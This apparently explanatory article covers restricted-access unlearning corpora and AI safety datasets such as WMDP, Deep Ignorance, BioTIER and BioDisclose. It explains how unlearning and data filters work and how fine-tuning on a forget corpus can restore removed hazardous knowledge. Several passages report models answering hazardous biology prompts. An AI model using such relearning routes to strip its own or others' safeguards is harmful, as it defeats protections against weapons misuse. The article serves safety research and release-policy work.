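# Restricted access to hazardous unlearning corpora and AI safety datasets

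## What these datasets are and why some are withheld

Hazardous unlearning corpora are collections of text on dangerous subjects, such as engineering viruses or breaking into computers, that AI researchers gather to keep that knowledge out of AI models. A developer who wants a language model to know ordinary biology but not the biology of weapons must specify the difference, usually by collecting examples of what the model should not know. The resulting file is also useful to anyone seeking the dangerous knowledge, so some dataset creators publish their test questions, code and models but give the text only to people who apply for it.

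Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, certain knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) is better known for its datasets on biological, chemical and cyber weapons, but it also tests unlearning on a harmless subject, physics, using a small open model. The text that represents the knowledge to be removed is called a forget corpus. Li and colleagues made theirs from openly licensed textbooks, removing most of the equations and exercises and cutting the rest into paragraph-length chunks. A retain corpus is harmless text, such as encyclopaedia articles, that keeps the model's other abilities intact during unlearning. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks used to measure a model, whereas the corpora are used to change it. Li and colleagues took their benchmark from MMLU, a large collection of four-choice exam questions.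 Accuracy on physics fell from 38.8% to 22.2%, about what guessing yields, while accuracy on mathematics fell only from 34.6% to 33.5%. When they tried unlearning law, the model lost its legal knowledge, but its score in jurisprudence, which they had wanted to preserve, also fell from 71.3% to 32.4%.

A pretraining filter removes documents on a chosen subject before training begins, so the model never learns from them. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered medicine out of a training collection while trying to keep biology. They chose medicine because they could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities. Their filtered models scored little better than chance on medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

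Dual-use describes anything that can be used for both legitimate work and harm. Lewis, Millett and colleagues point out in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2018) that an account of how a common drug works helps doctors but could also help someone adapt a germ to resist the drug. They see no clear line in biology between facts that are safe to share and facts that only a criminal could want, which is a large part of why these datasets cause problems.

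### The unlearning objective

Most unlearning methods come down to minimising one number, the loss:

L = L_forget + α · L_retain

L_forget is a score on passages from the forget corpus that falls as the model gets worse at handling them. L_retain is a score on passages from the retain corpus that rises as the model drifts from its old behaviour on them. The weight α (alpha) sets how much that drift counts. The model forgets much of what it should keep if α is too low, and hardly changes if it is too high. The right value depends on the model and on the scale of the two scores. For an early version of their method, Li and colleagues settled on 5,000 for one model and 7 for another.

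Methods differ mostly in what they use for L_forget. The simplest choice is gradient ascent, which increases the model's error in predicting the next word of the forget corpus, whereas ordinary training reduces that error. Li and colleagues developed Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which changes the model's activations. These are the lists of numbers that a language model computes for each token (a word or piece of a word) at each layer, and later layers compute from what earlier ones produce. RMU disrupts the activations for hazardous text and is meant to leave them unchanged for everything else.

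Before starting, the researcher makes a frozen copy of the model, chooses one layer, and fixes a random direction **u** and a scale c. A single update then goes as follows.

1. Draw one passage from the forget corpus and one from the retain corpus.
2. Run the forget passage through the model and read off the activations at the chosen layer. L_forget is the squared distance between each token's activations and the meaningless point c · **u**, averaged over the passage.
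3. Run the retain passage through both the model and the frozen copy. L_retain is the squared distance between the two sets of activations, again averaged over tokens.
4. Add L_forget to α times L_retain. Work out which way each weight in the chosen layer and the two layers before it would have to move to lower the total, and move it slightly that way.

The loop repeats with fresh passages. At the first update the model and its frozen copy are identical, so L_retain is zero and has no effect, and the forget passage alone determines how the weights change. Once the model has drifted, L_retain does nothing except pull it back towards its original state.

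The forget corpus is therefore harder to replace than the retain corpus. *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (2025) notes that methods usually assume a specific forget dataset, while researchers have more freedom in choosing the retain dataset. Li and colleagues assembled harmless biology papers as a retain corpus but found that RMU did better with general Wikipedia text, because training on text too close to the forbidden subject tended to restore the model's knowledge of it. A team without the original retain corpus can download a substitute, but rebuilding the forget corpus takes people who know the hazardous field.

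Training on the benchmark questions, which are often public, would produce a model that fails those questions but may still know the subject. For example, a model trained to miss an exam question about the unit of force may still explain Newton's laws correctly when asked about pushing a shopping trolley. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, call this under-forgetting, where the knowledge resurfaces when someone paraphrases the question or asks it indirectly. Li and colleagues kept their test questions out of the unlearning procedure for a related reason, since they wanted methods that use a limited sample of a field to remove all knowledge of it. Training on the questions would also ruin them as a measure, because a low score could mean either that the model has lost the subject or that it has learned to get those particular questions wrong.

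### Building filters and testing for relearning

Forget corpora can also be used to build pretraining filters. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) had a language model extract a list of telltale terms from the 24,453 documents of the WMDP biology forget corpus. They then searched every document in a large training collection for those terms. More than 90% passed without further checks. Documents with two or more listed terms went to a small classifier, trained on labelled examples, which estimated how likely each one was to be hazardous. A public-health notice telling people to cover their coughs might mention pathogens often enough to reach the classifier, which should then let it through. The classifier took less than 1% as much computation as training the models.

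Some filters don't need such a corpus. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) recounts that the developers of Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences, left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group of organisms that includes animals and plants) out of its training data. Developers can filter genomes by organism, but ordinary prose has no such labels, so filtering it requires examples, or at least a good description, of what to look for.

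The corpus is also well suited to testing whether a treated model can relearn the knowledge. *ConceptGuard* (2026), a benchmark paper, treats unlearning as a candidate remedy rather than a settled one, because current methods may only hide what a model knows. To test this, evaluators fine-tune the treated model, meaning they train it a little further, on text about the forbidden subject and record how much text it takes to restore the ability. O'Brien and colleagues did this with the same biology forget corpus that had supplied their list of terms. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) ran a harmless version of the test with medical papers. In their largest experiment, a model trained on filtered text caught up with an unfiltered one at predicting such papers after training on only about 100,000 tokens of them.

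That test works the same way whatever the motive of the person running it. Anyone can copy an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its weights, and fine-tune it at home. A defender who fine-tunes it on a forget corpus learns how well the safeguard holds, while an attacker who uses the same file, code and settings gets a model whose safeguard is weakened or gone. Better curation cannot remove this conflict, because the better the corpus covers the hazardous subject, the more the defender can trust the test and the more the attacker gains from the file.

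### Information hazards and the case for openness

An information hazard is a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Lewis and colleagues take the idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and argue that in biology, information is increasingly a bigger security concern than physical materials.

Much of the material in forget corpora is already public. The WMDP biology corpus, for example, consists of research papers that its compilers selected from PubMed, a public index. Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, gives a reason to think that this selection matters. When a laboratory assembled horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from commercially supplied DNA, specialists already knew it was possible, but press coverage explained the implications to everyone else. Esvelt argues that even citing hazardous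 material that is already public adds slightly to the danger, since enough citations put the details within anyone's reach, and he deliberately omits the citations from one paragraph of the article. A corpus that experts have assembled by subject could make such details accessible faster than scattered citations do, because it can be obtained in a single download.

Whether that is worth preventing depends a good deal on the adversary. Lewis and colleagues reason that a few sophisticated groups would probably find accessible material on their own, so sharing it adds little risk and helps defenders. Many unskilled adversaries might never find it, in which case even information that is easy to rediscover deserves some protection.

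The case for openness rests on harm that secrecy has done. In 2013 researchers identified what they took to be a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise, and they got permission to publish without its genetic sequence. This kept most laboratories from working on a treatment, although it had seemed the responsible choice. When other groups obtained the organism, their results contradicted the original report on both the sequence and the antitoxins. Lewis and colleagues think this shows that too much caution can make it harder to assess the risk at all. Publishing alarming results has sometimes helped, too. Critics said a 2001 paper on a modified mousepox virus that killed vaccinated mice should never have appeared, but other experts credited it with prompting work on smallpox drugs by showing that a vaccine alone would not be enough.

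AI researchers make a similar argument about their own field. Li and colleagues published their questions because private tests of dangerous abilities keep outsiders from measuring and reducing those abilities. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that language models let people with limited training match or beat experts. It defends publication by arguing that concealing the finding would hide a fast-changing risk from the people who have to govern it. The paper leaves out operational detail.

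*The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) argues that a pretraining filter can suppress whatever its operator dislikes. If a weapons filter also removed vaccine research, outsiders who could not read the examples used to build it would have a hard time showing this.

Both arguments are sound but limited, and neither means that an owner must publish everything or nothing. Lewis and colleagues want disclosure to favour well-meaning users over malicious ones as much as possible, and they give checking who gets access as one way to do this.

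### Forms of access

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of access to AI models, from fully closed to fully open. Datasets can be ordered similarly, and the table lists forms of access from most open to most closed.

| Form of access | What the applicant gets | What the owner learns about the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Open download | The whole file | Next to nothing; perhaps a download count |
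| Automatic approval | The whole file, after logging in, sharing contact details and accepting conditions | An account name and contact details that nobody has checked |
| Manual approval | The whole file, if the owner agrees | Contact details and answers to the owner's questions, before any release |
| Request-only access | The whole file, direct from the owner | Whatever the form or correspondence asks for |
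| Analysis on the owner's machines | Results, and as much sight of the text as the owner allows | Who the applicant is and what they ran |
| Testing by the owner on others' behalf | A score or a yes-or-no answer | The model or data under test, unless encryption hides it |
| Complete withholding | Only what the owner's publications describe | Nothing |

A gated repository is a page on a model hub (a website where developers share models and datasets) whose files open only after the user has accepted conditions or obtained approval. Approval can be automatic or manual. Automatic approval is the default on the largest such hub, according to Hugging Face's *Gating Group Collections*, a guide for organisations. It records users' names but refuses no one. Request-only access removes the file from public pages. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that handles requests for the WMDP biology corpus,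 uses a form that requires a name, an email address, institutional affiliations, a list of every collaborator who may see the data and, for academics, the principal investigator. Applicants agree to share the data only with the collaborators they have listed.

The main division in the table is between request-only access and the rows below it. Up to and including request-only access, the applicant gets a copy of the data. The owner can refuse applicants and, on Hugging Face, revoke access already granted, but revoking access does not delete copies already downloaded. In the rows below, the owner keeps the text. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes the equivalent for models, which Toby Shevlane named structured access. People use a capability through an interface that the developer controls, so the developer can enforce rules, monitor use and revoke permission.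 Biological tools already offer something close to this. Biohub, which runs an online platform of biological models, has a form titled *Request for Research Access* that scientists can use to ask for permission to work with restricted keywords or sequences. A review may take up to 30 days.

If the owner of a forget corpus runs the relearning test for other laboratories, the corpus stays private, but a laboratory may have to hand over an unreleased model to get its score. Esvelt's proposal for screening DNA orders shows how cryptography might protect both parties. Companies that make DNA would send encrypted fragments of their orders for comparison with a private database of hazardous sequences, and would learn only whether something matched. This would keep both the customers' orders and the database secret. That design relies on exact matches between short sequences. Fine-tuning a model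 on a corpus takes much more computation, so the owner of a forget corpus would more likely have to rely on a contract and a trusted machine.

Complete withholding is the only form of restriction that leaves the owner with no information about demand, because nobody applies for access. It also prevents outsiders from repeating the work, as happened for a time with the botulinum sequence.

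## What two projects published and what they held back

The WMDP and *Deep Ignorance* teams dealt with much of the same text but made different decisions about it. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, created WMDP in 2024 with SecureBio, the data company Scale AI and researchers at more than a dozen universities. EleutherAI, a non-profit group that trains language models in the open, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, released *Deep Ignorance* in August 2025. O'Brien and colleagues revised it in February 2026, and it appeared that year at ICLR, a machine learning conference.

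### Writing questions that stop short of the hazard

Li and colleagues designed the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) to measure dangerous knowledge without writing it down, because a dataset of truly sensitive facts would help attackers. They sorted knowledge into three colour-coded levels of hazard. Green is general knowledge that a model should keep, such as what mitochondria do. Yellow is expert knowledge that borders on weapons work, such as the methods virologists use to reconstruct viruses. Red is knowledge that someone could use directly, and their example is a cookbook for smallpox. The published questions all come from the yellow level, in the hope that a model that loses yellow knowledge will also lose much of the red.

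They found yellow questions differently in each field. In biology they asked about precursors. Research that makes existing pathogens more dangerous comes before the development of new ones, so a model without knowledge of the first should do poorly at the second. In cybersecurity they asked about components, since a cyberweapon needs several working parts, and they chose parts with mainly offensive uses so that unlearning would harm defenders less. Chemistry was harder because questions on a single topic, such as synthesis, can range from harmless to very dangerous, so they settled for questions near the boundary with red.

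Some subjects never got as far as a question. Li and colleagues decided that a public benchmark should not even list certain areas of dual-use biology, and they added nothing on releasing a pandemic pathogen beyond what their questions on historical weapons programmes covered. The questions they did write went through three checks:

1. Subject experts flagged any question that looked sensitive to them, using their own views of the risks. The team dropped flagged questions immediately.
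2. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more experts judged every question in those fields.
3. Outside lawyers helped the team check the benchmark against US export controls, namely the International Traffic in Arms Regulations and the Export Administration Regulations. These cover technical information as well as physical goods.

Another team could copy these steps fairly easily but would have more trouble copying the standard, because the paper does not include the criteria the experts applied or how often they disagreed. Li and colleagues admit that the benchmark might still serve as a roadmap for attackers, and they offer the checks as their answer.

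### The 122 private questions

Li and colleagues removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive but kept them as a private test of whether the proxy works. If yellow knowledge is a good proxy for red, a model should do about as well on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. They tested this with Zephyr-7B, a small open model. RMU cut the model's score on the public biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing would give 25%. Its scores on the private questions were close to its public scores both before and after unlearning.

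This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited. A single model tested twice gives only two points of comparison, and with 122 questions, chance alone can easily move a score by four points in either direction. The private questions are also multiple-choice and come from the same project, so the test can't show whether a low score means that a model would be useless to someone planning an attack. Li and colleagues warn that relying on WMDP alone could give a false sense of safety. Nobody outside the project can repeat the comparison, but keeping the questions private makes it unlikely that developers have trained on them.

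### Which version of WMDP

WMDP changed within weeks of its release. The first version, from March 2024, had 4,157 questions and an unlearning method called CUT, which was meant to steer a model's activations on hazardous text towards those of a novice. Further experiments showed that the direction of the steering hardly mattered and that CUT worked by making the activations larger. The team then simplified CUT into RMU.

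According to the project's README, the instructions that accompany its code, Li and colleagues fixed formatting errors in the questions in April 2024. They also removed some cybersecurity questions for being too long and some biology questions for having too little potential for misuse, and they credit people at Google DeepMind and OpenAI for their help. The May 2024 paper uses the remaining 3,668 questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

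Some results also differ between versions. In the May 2024 paper, the model that had unlearned physics still scored 27.0% on physics, compared with 22.2% in another version, and it lost more of its mathematical ability. Anyone comparing a new method with WMDP's results needs to know which version those results come from.

### The text behind the questions

The biology forget corpus includes the papers that the question writers worked from. Li and colleagues describe three checks for the questions but no similar review of the papers. They also don't say whether the papers behind the 122 private questions stayed in the corpus. If they did, the corpus probably contains the answers to questions that experts thought too sensitive to publish, which is a good reason to be more careful with the corpus than with the benchmark.

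Li and colleagues built the cybersecurity forget corpus differently, by searching GitHub, a public site for sharing code, for passages on relevant topics. A language model rated each passage from 0 to 10 for detailed, usable instructions on attacking computers, and they kept only those that scored 9 or more. This selects for practical usefulness to an attacker much more directly than collecting research papers. They also found that fine-tuning a treated model on this corpus restored its score on the cybersecurity questions. Yet SecureBio's request form covers only the biology papers. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but it mentions that the experts' concerns centred on biology and chemistry and that most cybersecurity knowledge is also useful for defence.

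The team published retain corpora for both fields, even though RMU worked better with Wikipedia text, because they hoped other researchers could use the corpora to make unlearning more precise. With Wikipedia as the retain corpus, RMU cut Zephyr-7B's virology score from 52.4% to 25.9%, about chance level, while its college biology score fell only from 68.1% to 63.2%. A method that made good use of harmless biology papers might preserve more of the model's virology knowledge. The biology retain corpus was also fairly safe to publish, since the team had excluded every paper in the forget corpus and any paper that matched keywords from the question topics.

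The researchers published chemistry questions but did no unlearning for chemistry, because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to a model's general abilities. The project describes no chemistry forget corpus, so there is none to guard or leak.

| WMDP item | What it contains | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 3,668 since April 2024 | Public |
| Sensitive biology questions | 122 | Withheld |
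| Biology forget corpus | 24,453 research papers | SecureBio's form; later a Hugging Face page, with terms that the project's README does not give |
| Cybersecurity forget corpus | About 1,000 documents from GitHub | A Hugging Face page; outside the scope of SecureBio's form |
| Retain corpora | 66,360 general biology papers, plus general computing passages | Public |
| Economics, law and physics forget corpora | Passages from openly licensed textbooks | Public |
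| Keywords for screening the biology retain corpus | Terms from the question topics | Withheld |
| Record of which paper each biology question came from | Links between questions and papers | Withheld |
| Code | RMU | Public, under the permissive MIT licence |
| Unlearned models | Versions of Zephyr-7B, Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B | Public |

The two withheld records are easy to overlook, and O'Brien and colleagues pointed out that they were missing. With a list matching questions to papers, a reader could go straight to the relevant passages, and researchers could check whether a model had lost the contents of a given paper.

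### Access to the biology forget corpus over time

SecureBio runs the only request procedure described in the project's documents. Under its undated form, the data may be shared beyond the listed collaborators only with explicit permission. Applicants without an institution may type "N/A" in that field. The opening page has no question about why they want the data, and it includes an instruction to send an email if the dataset hasn't arrived within 24 hours. That is enough time to read an application, but it leaves little time to contact a supervisor or an employer.

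Applicants for the corpus face a much lighter check than the WMDP paper recommends for models. They supply their own details on a form that does not mention verification. For hazardous models, Li and colleagues suggest that developers give full versions only to approved users, after verifying their identity and intentions.

By 2025 there was another route to the biology forget corpus besides SecureBio's form. The Center for AI Safety's *WMDP Benchmark* collection on Hugging Face lists repositories for the biology and cybersecurity forget corpora, both last updated on 29 May 2025. The download counter shows 565 for the biology papers and about 25,700 for the benchmark questions. A later version of the README includes the biology corpus among the datasets available for download, links to the Hugging Face repository and doesn't mention the form.

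The route has therefore changed, but neither document shows whether access is now less restricted, which depends on how the Center for AI Safety has set up the repository. With automatic approval, anyone with an account could have the file within minutes. That would be a weaker control than the form in principle, though perhaps not in practice if SecureBio approved nearly everyone. Manual approval could be as strict as the form or stricter. If the repository has no approval step, the restriction has ended. The update date shows only that something in the repository changed that day. The README has dated notes on two rounds of changes to the questions but none on access to the corpus.

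A researcher who wants the corpus now has to meet the conditions on the repository itself. People who received it through the form promised not to pass the file on, and neither the collection page nor the README releases them from that promise. Anyone who cites WMDP as a precedent for restricting a dataset should specify that they mean the form arrangement, since the current terms may be quite different.

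### How *Deep Ignorance* turned the corpus into a filter

O'Brien and colleagues used the forget corpus as examples of what to remove from training data and WMDP's general biology papers as examples of what to keep. They set some papers aside for tuning and testing, which left 15,231 from the forget corpus for building the filter. The main text of the paper credits all 24,453 with supplying the list of telltale terms, but an appendix gives the smaller number. They made the list as follows:

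1. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, read each paper and picked out scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary writing.
2. The same model considered each term by itself and confirmed whether it was relevant to biological risk.
3. The researchers discarded terms that were too common in harmless biology. A term stayed only if papers from the forget corpus accounted for at least 40% of its appearances.

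This produced 6,178 terms. In tests, the list caught 98% of hazardous documents, but when the test set included ordinary web pages, only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. The third step required the retain corpus, so a team with only the forget corpus could not have built the filter in the same way.

The classifier that checks the flagged documents needed more varied examples, because the forget corpus consists almost entirely of scientific papers and the same knowledge might appear on the web in a lecture or a news story. O'Brien and colleagues had a smaller Llama model rewrite papers from the corpus as lecture transcripts, exams and articles, which added about 60,000 documents. They also had the larger model label a sample of web pages. They set the classifier to reject a document if any part of it had more than about a 1% estimated chance of being hazardous.

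They trained models with several combinations of these two stages. The strictest version used the list alone and removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training collection, or about 35 million out of 410 million. The resulting model answered 24.4% of WMDP biology questions correctly in a format where it rated each answer without seeing the alternatives, compared with 36.3% for a model trained on the unfiltered data. The average score on general tests fell only from 56.1% to 55.5%. The filtered models also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning better than earlier safeguards did.

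### What *Deep Ignorance* released

The project published its models as well as its results. EleutherAI's *deep ignorance unfiltered*, the description that accompanies the baseline model, lists 18 models: the baseline and 17 others with filtered training data or other safeguards. It also lists 101 checkpoints from the main phase of training and 11 from the final phase, which let researchers see when knowledge appears or fails to appear. Few groups could produce these themselves, because the training took place under a computing contract worth $476,000. The models let outsiders study the effects of filtering without handling any hazardous text.

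O'Brien and colleagues also improved the WMDP questions. They found that a model could score 46% on the biology set just by choosing the longest answer each time. Their public versions separate questions that have likely shortcuts from those that don't, and include the format in which the model can't compare answers. They could do this because Li and colleagues had published the questions, which let outsiders find a flaw that the original checks had missed.

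| *Deep Ignorance* item | What it contains | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 18, each with 6.9 billion parameters | Public |
| Saved stages of training | Up to 101 in the main phase and 11 in the final phase | Public for most models |
| Code | Software for the project | Public |
| Reworked WMDP biology questions | Two versions that reduce guessing | Public |
| Unfiltered training data | About 410 million documents for the main phase and 89 million for the final phase | Public |
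| Documents the filter removed | About 35 million from the main phase, under the strictest filter | Withheld |
| List of filter terms | 6,178 terms | A random sample of 100 in the paper; full list absent from the Hugging Face collection |
| Trained classifier | The second stage of the filter | Absent from the Hugging Face collection |
| Rewritten WMDP papers | About 60,000 lectures, exams and articles | Absent from the Hugging Face collection |
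| Questions based on WMDP abstracts | 1,000, for testing models that can look things up | Absent from the Hugging Face collection |

O'Brien and colleagues list the project's models and data in a Hugging Face collection, which labels both training datasets as unfiltered. Had they also published the cleaned data, anyone could have compared it with the original and recovered the removed documents, the one thing they explicitly withheld.

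In a blog post, O'Brien and colleagues argue that they can be "relatively transparent" about their data and results because the knowledge they filtered is only a proxy and not unsafe in itself. They also complain that companies mention filtering their training data without explaining how they did it or measuring how well it worked, and they invite others to attack the released models. Their paper adds that the project relied on existing datasets, introduced no new attacks and released models weaker than others already available. It says they withheld the removed documents as a precaution.

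The case for openness is strongest for the models and the questions. It is less clear for the removed documents, because withholding them gives only partial protection. The original data is public and the paper explains how to build the filter, so a team with the papers in WMDP's forget corpus and enough computing power could build a similar filter and extract much the same documents. The protection therefore depends partly on who can get those papers, which EleutherAI does not control.

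The two projects are also in some tension over the papers themselves. SecureBio gave them out only on request. O'Brien and colleagues call the same collection "a fairly harmless proxy", though they also think that assembling good text for fine-tuning could be one of the main obstacles for an attacker. These views are compatible if the risk comes from the experts' selection and not from any single paper. Tests by O'Brien and colleagues give this some support. When they fine-tuned models on equal amounts of text, the WMDP papers restored more knowledge than the removed documents that their classifier had rated most hazardous. They expect an attacker with all of the removed documents would narrow the gap.

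## Deciding what to release and what to restrict

A project on hazardous knowledge produces many files besides its main dataset, and publishing one can undo the restriction on another, as the cleaned training data from *Deep Ignorance* would have done. A team can catch most problems of this kind by going through everything it has made before publishing any of it:

1. List every artefact, which here means anything the project has produced that someone could copy, including intermediate records.
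2. Write down what other researchers need each item for, and whether a smaller or redacted version would do.
3. Estimate the marginal risk of each item, meaning the harm its release adds beyond what is possible with material already available.
4. Check whether anyone could rebuild a restricted item from the items due for release.
5. Give each item the least restrictive form of access that keeps the added harm acceptable, and record the reason and a date for review.

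### Listing the items and their uses

| Artefact | What other researchers need it for | What it could add for an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Measuring models and comparing methods | Hints about which facts matter |
| Forget corpus | Running unlearning and testing for relearning | Text that experts have already selected, ready for fine-tuning |
| Labels | Checking how the team classified its material | A guide to the most useful passages |
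| Prompts that try to draw out hazardous answers | Testing whether a model refuses | Wording that works |
| Model answers | Checking the scoring | Instructions, if they are correct |
| Classifier | Filtering training data and auditing the filter | A tool for finding hazardous text in a large collection |
| Model weights | Testing the safeguard | Little if the model has lost the knowledge, a great deal if it has relearned it |

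Model weights need particular care because a team that publishes its unlearned model may also have a copy that relearned the removed knowledge during testing.

Labels can be sensitive even without the text they describe. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 52 language models refuse dangerous questions about biology. One theme accounted for 42–45% of the hazardous prompts that the four most cautious models answered, and most of the 52 models answered every prompt on it. The paper calls this theme only "CA-1" because its real name would point attackers to a gap in nearly every model's safeguards.

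The second step works best when the team considers which tasks people need the data for, rather than going file by file. Someone checking the statistics in a paper needs the scores and the labels, but not the text that was scored. In *BioDisclose*, Zhu, Liu and Gu (2026) tested how much biomedical detail five commercial models reveal. They plan their release along these lines, and say they can release their annotations separately from the raw answers. Others could then repeat the analysis without seeing the sensitive text, though they couldn't check whether the annotators had graded an answer correctly.

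### Estimating marginal risk

Let R(S) be the expected harm when a set of items S is public, on top of everything that other people have published. The marginal risk of one more item, x, is then

R(S ∪ {x}) − R(S)

where S ∪ {x} is the same set with x added. Nobody can put trustworthy numbers on R, but the formula still helps. It shows that a frightening subject is not enough to justify a restriction, because a file on that subject may add almost nothing to what is in any university library. It also shows that the answer depends on what else the team releases. An answer key, for example, adds little until the questions are public too.

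The existing material now includes whatever people can get from public models. Marshall and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model, gave substantive answers to 379 of their 398 hazardous prompts. Adding other models they tested raised the total only to 388. They didn't check whether the answers were accurate, so the figures are an upper limit on what an attacker could learn. Publishing a general explanation adds less risk if a free model will give the same one. But publishing a well-chosen question may add more, because readers can get an answer immediately, so a team can't assume that a question is safe to release just because its answer is left out.

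### Where BioTIER and BioDisclose drew the line

Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote the 542 BioTIER prompts, and each prompt went through three rounds of review and needed consensus approval. The prompts fall into three sets, each with its own advice on whom a model should answer:

- **Catastrophe Avoidance** (249 prompts) covers a narrow group of topics with the highest risk, such as evading the checks that companies run on orders for DNA. Marshall and colleagues want developers to remove this material from training data and models to refuse everyone, except researchers checking that the removal worked.
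- **Biomedical DURC** (149 prompts) covers dual-use research of concern, such as general methods for engineering viruses. Scientists whose identity someone has verified, and whose institutions oversee their work, should get answers.
- **Related Biology** (144 prompts) covers harmless biology, including basic questions about alarming subjects. Everyone should get answers.

This advice is about what models should tell people, but a dataset owner could sort documents in the same way. A separate tag marks prompts about Select Agents, the pathogens and toxins that US rules control most tightly, so an owner could also restrict only that part of a set. Drawing the boundaries is harder. Marshall and colleagues admit that their experts had to use subjective judgement, and developers don't share a standard, since only 10 of the 398 hazardous prompts were consistently refused by every model.

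The prompts are available only on request, to organisations with a track record in AI safety research, and the paper makes no exception for the harmless set. The risk of misuse alone would not justify restricting those 144 prompts, but keeping developers from training on the test might. Marshall and colleagues hold back a further set of prompts to detect such training. A team should record which reason applies to each item, because a restriction that protects a test can end when the test is retired, while one that prevents misuse should continue until the same material is easy to find elsewhere.

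Restricting the prompts has not prevented publication of the results. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes a public dashboard that tracks the scores of models from ten developers over time. Outsiders can see when a model starts refusing more questions, but without the prompts they can't judge whether it should have refused them.

BioDisclose applies different rules to different parts of one benchmark. It has 24 scenarios, each presented in four ways (for example, as part of an academic paper) and in five wordings, which makes 480 prompts. Zhu and colleagues gave them to five models and graded the 2,400 answers from 0 to 3. Their release plan follows the grades:

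- Refusals (grade 0) and general concepts (grade 1) can usually go out after routine screening.
- Answers with some relevant details (grade 2) may need redaction.
- Answers that set out a complete procedure (grade 3) stay out of the unrestricted release.

The rates in the paper imply that only about 57 answers, or 2.4%, were complete procedures, so other researchers lose little if these are withheld. The roughly 800 answers with partial details, about a third of the total, are harder to decide on. Screening the answers with low grades also matters, because a program assigned the grades. When Zhu and colleagues compared the program with human graders on 250 answers, it missed about 9% of those that people had judged detailed or complete. A team that published everything with a low automatic grade would release some of these by mistake.

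The unrestricted part of the plan also includes the scoring rules, the code, the overall results, and versions of the scenarios and prompts with placeholders for sensitive details. Researchers would have to apply for the original high-risk prompts and the complete answers, and might receive only the part they need. For each item, Zhu and colleagues ask whether its scientific value for evaluation or auditing outweighs the added misuse risk of wider distribution. This is the right comparison, but two careful people could still disagree about the same grade 2 answer. The paper is also inconsistent about the terms, since its ethics statement requires users to accept conditions before getting the data, while an appendix describes part of the release as unrestricted.

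### Checking whether someone could rebuild an item

Restricting an item achieves little if it is easy to reconstruct. The simplest check is to give a colleague from outside the project everything due for release, including the paper, and ask how close they could get to each restricted item and how much time, effort and money it would take. If they could get very close in, say, an afternoon, the team can restrict another item, remove the detail that makes reconstruction easy, or drop the ineffective restriction. The team should not share the findings with anyone else.

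The result won't stay valid for long. The AI Security Institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) introduces ReproBAIT, a test developed with SecureBio that measures whether AI agents can recreate biological AI tools from limited information. The institute expects agents to get better at this and warns that this could undermine safeguards that depend on keeping a tool closed. A dataset owner should therefore repeat the check when much stronger models appear, even if the dataset hasn't changed.

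Sometimes the data is the only real obstacle, because an attacker who has it can easily afford the computing. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* reports an experiment in which researchers removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn patterns in protein sequences. Further training on sequences from the missing virus families restored the lost performance, and the computing time cost only about $80 even for the largest models.

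After this check, the team can work from open download towards complete withholding and stop at the first form of access that addresses its specific worry. A login may be enough to prevent anonymous copying. If the worry is that an approved applicant might leak the file, the owner has to keep the text and run the analysis itself.

### Biosecurity Data Levels

The most detailed proposal for matching data to controls comes from biology. In February 2026, Bloomfield, Black and colleagues urged governments, research funders and other organisations to restrict a narrow set of pathogen data (*Biological data governance in an age of AI*). *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), which depend on what an AI model could learn from the data. The levels are named after laboratory biosafety levels, but the two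 scales don't correspond.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Condition of access | Main technical controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below; this covers the vast majority of biological data | None | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes | Managed access | Usage logs, alerts for unusual activity, limits on bulk downloads |
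| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive outside a host or escape detection | Accredited identity | The above, plus physical security keys and hidden marks that help trace leaks |
| BDL-3 | What makes viruses that infect humans spread, cause severe disease, or resist immunity and treatment | Approval of the use | The above, plus analysis in a secure facility, decoy records and checks on how users type |
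| BDL-4 | How variants of potential pandemic viruses become more dangerous than known natural strains | Screening in advance | The above, plus facial recognition and a full record of where data came from |

Under managed access, how much a user may obtain depends on the risk of the material and on checks on the user. The upper levels use a trusted research environment, a secure facility where approved users bring their code to the data and only checked results leave. Health researchers already use such facilities, though not for training large AI models. Some other controls are less mature. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues say that hidden marks are hard to preserve when someone edits the data, and that durably hiding sensitive data from the people working with it may be impossible.

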